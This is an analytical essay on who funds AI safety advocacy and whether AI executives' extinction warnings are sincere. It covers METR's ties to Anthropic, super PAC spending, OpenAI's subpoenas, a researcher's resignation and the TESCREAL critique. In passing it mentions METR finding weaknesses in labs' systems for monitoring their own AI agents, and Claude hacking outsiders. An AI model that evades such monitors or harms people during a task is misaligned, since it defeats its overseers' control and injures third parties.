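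### Fellows, campaigners and reporters

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which denied promoting any policy agenda. Fellows give a busy office free expertise that it lacks, so a donor who funds them can get a senator's staff to think about a subject without hiring a lobbyist.

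*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article from the same period, described effective altruists in Washington and their allies as pressing for reporting rules, licenses for AI firms, restrictions on open-source models and even a pause. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng blamed large companies for two of these policies, licenses and restrictions on open models. But apart from Altman's licensing proposal, companies have rarely asked for either in public. Independent advocates seem to have pushed for these barriers to entry harder than the firms that would profit from them.

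In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more direct financial interest in the resulting laws than Moskovitz did, so anyone who objects to the Horizon fellows should object at least as much to the fellows these companies helped fund.

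The grants to advocacy groups are easier to connect with particular bills. Open Philanthropy gave about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023 to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the May 2023 statement on extinction. The center's sister organization then co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, yet his money helped build up a group whose sister organization backed a stricter bill than Anthropic wanted. This is hard to explain if his grants were meant to raise the value of his shares.

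Bass made a similar accusation about journalism, writing that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporting fellowships and grants, promotes "AI Doom" in outlets including The Verge, Science and TIME. Protos found two awards to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million, in Coefficient's archive. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says donors do not control its reporting. Editors at the outlets also decide what to print. A researcher could test the accusation by comparing Tarbell-funded reporters' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat and with their own work from before the fellowships.

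People funded by donors worried about AI risk sometimes go on to do work those donors might not want. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* lists a $4.1 million grant from Open Philanthropy in February 2025 to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Two months later, one of Epoch's co-founders and two colleagues started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

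In September 2026 Dario Amodei named METR, the testing nonprofit whose independence Sacks disputed, as a suitable outside evaluator to work inside Anthropic. Two days later Bass responded with a post that, according to Protos, soon drew nearly 5 million views. He argued that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success, because Anthropic shares enriched the foundation behind METR's funders. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

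METR publishes a list of its main donors and a policy on conflicts of interest, and these answer some of the accusations.

| Alleged tie | METR's answer | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic pays METR** | It takes no money from AI companies, or from employees of those at the frontier | No payment has come to light |
| **Companies let METR use their models free** | It discloses this and describes the free use as significant | True, and a company could withdraw the favor |
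| **Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund METR** | Its donor list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient | Unproven, though METR also takes money from pooled funds |
| **Open Philanthropy funded METR in 2022** | The grant was walled off from METR's work | The money went to METR's parent organization, for general support |
| **Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, funds METR** | It lists his fund among its supporters | True |
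| **METR's staff are close to the labs** | It reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports | True |

Reports that Open Philanthropy funds METR trace back to two grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a project called ARC Evals. Open Philanthropy lists one grant of $265,000 and another of $1.25 million, the latter made in November 2022. It described the larger grant as two years of "general support", so it apparently did not stop ARC from spending the money on evaluations, though ARC could have chosen to keep the money separate from that work. According to METR's *Updates* page, the project left ARC in December 2023, about 13 months after the larger grant.

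The records show that Open Philanthropy funded ARC, METR's parent organization, while METR was still part of it. They do not show a grant to METR itself, and only ARC's accounts could settle whether ARC kept the grant separate from the evaluations team's funds. The grant would matter even if the separation was complete, because money for ARC's other research could have freed up donations for the evaluations team.

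Bass's accusation concerns the present, but it does not establish that Coefficient's money reaches METR. METR's list of funders is incomplete, ending with thanks to "many others", and readers cannot tell whose money a pooled fund passes on. One of METR's pooled funds is run by Longview Philanthropy, which first gave when METR was still an ARC project, according to Giving What We Can. Coefficient's money could have arrived this way, but Bass needed to show that it did.

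He could have found a more direct connection on METR's own list of donors. METR's rules exclude gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from outside investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 in 2025 from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, most of it in matching funds. METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who invested in Anthropic in the same round as Tallinn. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic.

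METR is unlikely to depend on Tallinn's $548,000 grant, which equals less than 1 percent of the approximately $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. But METR does not publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the $71 million came from people with a stake in Anthropic. Publishing the amounts would answer Bass better than a list of names.

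The personal ties are easier to document. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who led ARC, also came from OpenAI. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reported that other METR staff had worked at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who made grants for AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Experts on frontier models had few places outside the labs to learn about them. But an evaluator may hesitate to embarrass former colleagues or a company that could offer her a job.

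Barnes acknowledged part of the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where she wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from lab employees, within limits, but it has since stopped accepting them. She also wrote that the pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. Refusing the companies' money does not remove that pressure and may make it worse.

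METR also needs access to the companies' systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools in October 2026. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. This protects METR from censorship while it has access, but does less to ease the fear that a harsh report will prevent the next agreement.

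METR's published work provides some evidence about bias. In March 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October it reported similar problems at OpenAI. According to thezvi, it has questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk is low. That agreement fits poorly with Bass's label, "AI Doom Machine". But Anthropic would benefit most if the public feared AI in general and trusted Anthropic's models. If METR were helping Anthropic, it should be consistently gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI when the two present similar dangers. Two findings are too few to test this.

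### Lobbyists and super PACs

AI companies' political spending is far more public than their philanthropy. Federal disclosures for 2025 show about $26 million in lobbying by Meta and about $3 million each by OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's total includes lobbying on many subjects unrelated to AI. The totals also don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over state laws that year.

More of the money goes into elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry super PAC, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna.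 It supports candidates of both parties who prefer a national framework to separate state laws.

The group also supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his 2026 California primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Obernolte co-sponsored the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would freeze some state AI laws. The super PAC praised his existing record on AI, so its support is not evidence that he changed his mind for money. But the donors can get the laws they want without persuading anyone if their support helps keep legislators who already agree with them in Congress.

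On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules and works with its own super PACs. This is better evidence that an incumbent finances the campaign for regulation than anything in Bass's post, since the company made the gift itself and announced it. The gift also undermines the idea that the leading labs are acting together, because the president of Anthropic's main competitor was funding the opposition.

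The opposition has much more to spend. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the 2026 election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Not all of this concerned AI, but Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions alone were more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024. Anyone who believes that Moskovitz's grants manufactured public concern needs to explain why these larger sums did not reassure the public.

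The two sides fought mainly in primaries, where outside money can matter more because voters can't use party to choose between candidates. Leading the Future promised millions to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and he lost his House primary. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina beat a progressive challenger. Miller and colleagues reported that both networks largely stayed out of the general elections.

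Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered in November. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite more than $2 million from the network, as did Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana who had each received more than $500,000 in support. Dozens of its other candidates won, but it spent most of its money on people who already expected to win, so its overall record is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

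Democrats won almost everywhere, so AI alone cannot explain the losses. In exit polls, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their decision, but we cannot tell from this which way the issue moved them. The defeat of Representative Jimmy Gomez of California is more interesting, because he is a Democrat and his party's success does not explain it. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against him. But he had won narrowly before and might have lost anyway.

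Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to the network in September 2026, the same month OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. He may have changed his mind about regulation or decided the super PAC was hurting OpenAI's reputation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also suspected its critics of taking a rival's money. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents of its lobbying on SB 53.

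Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, so it was reasonable to ask who was paying for its work. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had taken no part in the lawsuit, both denied that Musk funded them. OpenAI had better grounds to suspect the Future of Life Institute, which received a $10 million donation from Musk in 2015.

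A subpoena can uncover contracts and messages that grant databases leave out, so it could provide better evidence than a map of donors. But OpenAI had little need for Calvin's conversations with legislators if it only wanted to know whether Musk had paid him. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly said of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great". Answering a large company's lawyers may also be expensive for a small group, even if it has nothing to hide, and critics who see this may decide to keep quiet.

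### From funding to influence

Donors usually look for people who already agree with them. Barnes was working on AI safety before anyone funded METR, and Obernolte had a record on AI before Leading the Future supported him. The best evidence of such selection is what people said before they received any money. Selection does not make the recipients insincere, but it affects whom the public hears. If a hundred researchers fear extinction and a hundred fear surveillance, and donors pay only the first group to work on policy full-time, legislators will hear much more about extinction.

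A group that depends on one donor for most of its budget may avoid subjects that would annoy the donor, even if the donor never asks it to. Coefficient supplied most of Tarbell's money, so Tarbell is more exposed to this than METR appears to be. Dependence would be visible if a group's positions changed when a large donor arrived or left, or if it criticized every AI company except the one its donor had invested in. The Center for AI Safety's sister organization backed a bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken, which counts against dependence in at least one important case.

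If a donor directly controls a group's work, there should be documents that show it, such as a contract that lets the donor approve publications or an email asking for a change. Bass inferred pressure from shareholdings and grants but cited no instruction from any donor. Control of a super PAC is hardly in dispute, since its founders and largest donors set its aims. Voters and lawmakers at least know what Andreessen wants from the super PAC Leading the Future.

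Political spending can also influence legislators who receive none of it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules. If she is right, the effect would appear among incumbents who feared the super PAC would target them as it had targeted Bores. One test would be whether legislators in competitive seats stopped sponsoring AI bills after the group announced its plans in August 2025.

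Coefficient and Tallinn's fund have records of applicants who narrowly missed a grant, which could settle much of the argument about their own grants. Those applicants should resemble the ones who narrowly got one. If the rejected applicants kept issuing the same warnings to smaller audiences, the donors mostly amplified views that people already held. If the rejected applicants lost interest in extinction risk, Sacks would have a much better case.

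## Evidence about sincerity from timing, outside experts and resignations

Several heads of AI companies talked about extinction before they had companies to protect. In October 2026 Scott Alexander gathered their early statements on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was answering critics who think companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators, and he called all of these stories "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the executives' fears predate their companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander supports a global pause in AI development, so he has a side in this dispute.

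### Warnings from before the companies existed

A warning is evidence of sincerity only if sincere people are more likely to give it than cynical ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 sincere executives would warn of extinction today, and that 90 out of 100 cynical ones would too, because they expect to profit from it. We would then learn nothing about an executive's sincerity from the warning. But suppose that 30 of the sincere executives and only three of the cynical ones would have given the same warning years before they had a company. An early warning would then multiply the odds that an executive is sincere by ten.

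By Alexander's account, Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The evidence is a 62-page debate about strategy, dated October 27 of that year, between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky (who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) and others. Taking part shows that he took the subject seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thought a disaster was.

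In July 2017 Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article in which Hedley recalls suggesting a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

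Hedley's suggestion closely resembles the coordination that Amodei asked for in September 2026, which critics called a cartel. In 2017 Amodei had no lead to protect, and a colleague thought the idea did not help the business. The 2017 record is better evidence than the 2013 debate because it concerns the policy that critics find suspicious as well as the fear behind it.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that governments should regulate its development. He added that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he presumably came to count OpenAI among the latter. He started OpenAI ten months after writing this, so he cannot have been protecting its sales, though he may already have been thinking about a lab of his own.

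Alexander also says that Altman "lied constantly" at OpenAI, but Alexander's argument requires only that Altman had little to gain from lying about this in 2015. A bigger problem is that Altman's statement, which predates OpenAI, is weak evidence of what he believes now. His request for licenses in 2023 fits what he wrote in 2015, but in 2025 he said that government approval of new models would be disastrous.

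Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and said he was increasingly inclined to favor some regulatory oversight. Alexander writes that Musk had no AI ventures at the time. But Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it that January, which weakens the example a little.

These statements make it very hard to argue that Amodei, Altman and Musk invented the danger to protect their companies. A fuller test would cover every executive who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including any who first mentioned the risk after they had something to sell.

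### Experts outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and, according to Alexander, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton was until he resigned. Still, neither has an obvious reason to want rules that protect OpenAI or Anthropic, and each has called his own life's work dangerous.

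Yann LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, is not worried. He also has a financial stake, since he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's figure. But he already held this view in 2023, before he had his own company, which suggests that he is sincere. He worked for Meta then, so the timing is weaker evidence of sincerity for him than for Amodei.

For the views of ordinary researchers, Alexander relies on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or higher. He also reports that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

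This is strong evidence that people without shares in AI companies worry about extinction. It doesn't show that they worry as much as people inside the companies, because Alexander cites no comparable survey of employees. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers also cover futures in which humans survive but lose control. Someone who answered 10 percent thinks a disaster is unlikely. And people who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it.

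Academics can also depend on companies for grants and future jobs. But this would explain the result only if companies had spread the fear through half of a large profession, whose members also hear LeCun call it absurd.

### What people gave up by resigning

Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity than answering a survey, because people who resign have more to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. What he stood to lose when he refused is better evidence of his sincerity than what he eventually lost. The clause is also evidence against the theory that warnings are advertising. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and a company that profited from that message would have no reason to silence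 him. But companies use such clauses to prevent every kind of criticism, so OpenAI may not have had warnings about AI risk in mind.

amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile newsletter article, lists more than $2.5 million in grants that Jaan Tallinn's fund recommended in 2024 and 2025 for Kokotajlo's advocacy group, the AI Futures Project. A researcher who leaves a lab to warn about AI can therefore find another career. But Kokotajlo could not have counted on those grants when he refused to sign, and a grant to a nonprofit is worth less to him than shares of his own.

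The most famous resignation is Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) put his time there at less than two months, but by either account he left before any shares vested. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. But Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI,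 so he could profit from his own warnings of extinction if such warnings raise the value of AI companies.

According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon also wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. An executive who was using warnings of extinction to sell a product would do the opposite. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

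Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A company that wanted to advertise itself as the safest lab would not choose that message. Hubinger kept his job, though, so the admission apparently did him little harm.

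In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi writes that labs discourage their staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies would not do this if they wanted to spread fear. That is a good argument against the cruder versions of the theory that the warnings are marketing, but a company that wanted to control the message might let its executives talk and keep everyone else quiet. Thezvi also reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. O'Callahan said he had enjoyed the work and loved the people.

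### The publicity around Coxon

Critics wondered how Coxon, who had almost no online following, had reached more than 170 million views. According to the X account amuse, The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so somebody had briefed the paper. Townhall reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Kokotajlo all reposted the thread within 15 minutes, and that the 14th person to repost it worked for Coefficient Giving. Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

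On September 9 Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward. "Not at all," Coxon said. The news site Pirate Wires later obtained an email from the same day in which a communications firm, DEY, tried to book him for an interview. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, two people told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. DEY's clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, so it evidently doesn't choose clients by their views on extinction.

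Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) made the fair point that Baier had asked about the whole campaign, not only the days before the post. If Pirate Wires is right, "Not at all" was at best misleading, and Coxon's statements about his publicity deserve less trust. The email dates from the day after the thread, so it does not show that DEY planned the thread. But RedState also relays a claim that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand.

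A person who hires a publicist may still be sincere. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) called the launch well orchestrated and described Coxon as a longtime "doomer" who had gone into big tech and chosen his moment. But he also thought that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

Coxon's history fits this description only in part. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and took the danger seriously from then on. But at OpenAI he was not especially vocal about safety, and he kept working on pretraining after a friend argued that it could be dangerous for the world. An infiltrator would be unlikely to act this way, and it is also a little odd for someone who feared extinction. He says he had expected governments to slow things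 down if necessary.

His early reading helps show that he is sincere, but it makes his resignation weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. He was afraid of AI before he saw the inside of a lab, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. His complaint was about what competition would make companies do later.

The coordination can't explain most of the attention, either. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, often with friends in the same advocacy groups, and few people noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought that the attack on Hugging Face and other events that year had made the public ready to listen, and that Coxon had no idea what was about to happen. Even if advocates planned the whole launch, that would be evidence of an activist campaign against Anthropic and OpenAI, not of either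 company being behind it. amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

### Would a plot make sense?

Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is the hardest to assess, because it depends on what the companies expected to gain. After Coxon's thread, Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026, mainly because of growing concerns about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reported that the market had expected the listing to raise at least $60 billion. Delaying it would be an odd choice if Altman had been warning about AI to attract investors. But Globes said he might only have announced a delay that OpenAI had already planned, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing.

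Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a suspicion, missing from Alexander's opening list of motives, that the companies want to slow their enormous spending on a race none of them can win. Such a plot would make sense, since an agreed slowdown would let every company save money without falling behind. Evidence for it would be signs that executives already wanted to spend less before they called for a slowdown. Anthropic's computing deals, which Calvin puts at $500 billion, suggest the opposite.

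### Building what they fear

Wilcox (2026) calls it hypocrisy that Amodei warns of doom while his company "aggressively builds and sells frontier models". Most people who thought a product might kill everyone would refuse to make it, so Amodei needs to explain why Anthropic builds AI. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He says the strategy works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier.

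People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether worried developers are justified in continuing to build it. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi argues that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander opposes telling worried companies and employees to stop on their own because, by thezvi's summary, he thinks this would make a good outcome less likely if the race went on without them. If the two disagree about whether a sincere person would stop, continuing to build is only weak evidence of insincerity.

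The race argument implies something easier to check, that someone who builds dangerous AI only because a rival would otherwise do it should want the government to stop everybody. Albergotti quotes the YouTuber Rob Miles, who thought that Anthropic needed a different approach to government and that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. Amodei has asked for a speed limit and for a government power to block dangerous models, but not for a halt.

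Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, which took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A promise to stop is good evidence of sincerity because keeping it might be very expensive. By 2026 Anthropic had far more revenue to lose than when it made the promise, and its models were closer to the point where it might have had to stop. A cynical company would drop the promise then, but so might a sincere believer in the race to the top, for fear that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful competitor. That fear was just as reasonable when Anthropic made the promise, so either it misjudged its competition or it promised more than it was prepared to do. Outsiders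 therefore have reason to give less weight to its other voluntary promises, such as its 14-day wait before using new models.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin published a list of nine actions by the company that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Amodei answered him at length, and thezvi reproduced the exchange.

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
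|---|---|
| **An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks** | This was ordinary business and came before his call to slow down |
| **Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy** | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| **A separate compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company** | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
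| **A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders mainly on "misconfiguration"** | Anthropic could have handled it better, and it later walked the letter back |
| **The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord** | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| **The draft bill** | Anthropic could have handled it better |

"Ordinary business" is the least convincing of these answers. In September Amodei had cited the speed at which AI was improving itself as a reason to slow down, and two of the items Calvin listed directly add to that speed. Amodei is right that they came before his essay, but he presumably knew about them when he wrote it.

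Amodei replied with his own list, which covered decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money or put it at risk. Outsiders can check some of his claims more easily than others. Customers could confirm that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block a lot of legitimate research. Amodei says that biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise looser ones. He also says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and that the delay probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. Only Anthropic knows how much of the lead it lost. The delay also protected the company from the lawsuits that David Sacks thinks a serious cyberattack would bring.

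Amodei acknowledged that the public could suspect ulterior motives behind any of these decisions. Thezvi accepted that the decisions had been expensive, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei claimed that the costly decisions on his list "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's, but the two lists bear on different questions. Expensive precautions are evidence that he believes in the danger. Calvin objected that the draft bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and a strict biology filter does not address that objection.

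### How sincere people can still profit

People find an argument more persuasive when they like its conclusion. Amodei may honestly believe that careful people have to be at the frontier, but the belief also allows him to run a company that Wilcox values at roughly $1.5 trillion. His early statements show that he feared AI before he had a company, but self-interest could still have shaped his view of who should build it.

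*What just happened?*, a critique from within the AI safety community, describes people who accepted arguments of this kind about how to make advanced AI go well and were committed to almost never calling out misuse of those arguments. If that is accurate, many of the people best placed to notice an executive deceiving himself were reluctant to tell him.

A company also doesn't need anyone to lie if it can hire people who already believe its warnings. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anthropic's warnings therefore helped it recruit a skilled researcher, who then worked on making its models more capable. Donors to advocacy groups select believers in a similar way. Hiring believers is risky for a company, because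 they may decide, as Coxon did, that it is not acting on the fears they share.

A sincere executive can still propose rules that suit his company. In Yandle's terms, he can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the story that executives made up the danger. But he also calls the regulatory capture story false, and to support that he would need to show that the rules executives want do not favor their companies. Altman could still have believed everything he wrote in 2015 when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency that might have protected OpenAI.

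## The TESCREAL claim of descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres argue that the ambition to build superhuman AI, and the ideas about humanity's future that go with it, descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They can accept that AI executives are sincere, because their complaint is about where the executives' beliefs came from.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where she and her colleagues also investigate the technology industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, according to TIME. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with R. U. Sirius, Torres described discovering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and publishing a critique of it. Torres later became a longtermist, then decided that longtermism was dangerous.

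The two coined their acronym while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for Truthdig, according to the website's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They drafted a paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", in 2023, and the journal *First Monday* published it in April 2024. The word had spread by then. Truthdig reported that Marc Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList" for a while.

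### The seven movements

Globaia has published an online digest of the paper that gives dates and leading figures for each movement.

| Movement | Beginning | Founders and leading figures | A central text | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transhumanism** | The word in 1957, the movement in the late 1980s | Julian Huxley; later Max More, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce | Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" (1957) | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind |
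| **Extropianism** | 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow | More's "Extropian Principles" | Intelligence and order should grow without limit, guided by free markets instead of governments |
| **Singularitarianism** | The word in 1991 | Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Self-improving AI will surpass people and transform history |
| **Cosmism** | 2010 | Ben Goertzel | Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) | People and sentient machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
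| **Rationalism** | 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's essays on the website LessWrong | People can train themselves to reason better |
| **Effective altruism** | 2011 | William MacAskill and Toby Ord | MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| **Longtermism** | The late 2010s | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves | MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority |

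Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong and has little to do with Descartes's philosophy. Goertzel's cosmism is also distinct from Russian Cosmism, a nineteenth-century movement with some of the same hopes.

### Why treat them as one bundle?

Gebru and Torres say the seven movements grew out of eugenics through transhumanism, share many of the same people and imagine similar futures. They also think these movements drive the race to build general AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, reports that they compare the movements to Christianity because their followers expect either utopia or apocalypse.

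The overlap in people is the easiest part of the claim to check. Globaia lists Bostrom as a figure in transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and Yudkowsky in Extropianism, singularitarianism and Rationalism. Goertzel, who started modern cosmism, also took part in Extropianism. Three men with an Extropian past therefore connect all seven movements, which is good evidence of some common history. It is weaker evidence about the members, since most people who became effective altruists after 2011 had probably never read an Extropian mailing list.

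*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accepts that the people grouped as TESCREAL share some unusual assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, but both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

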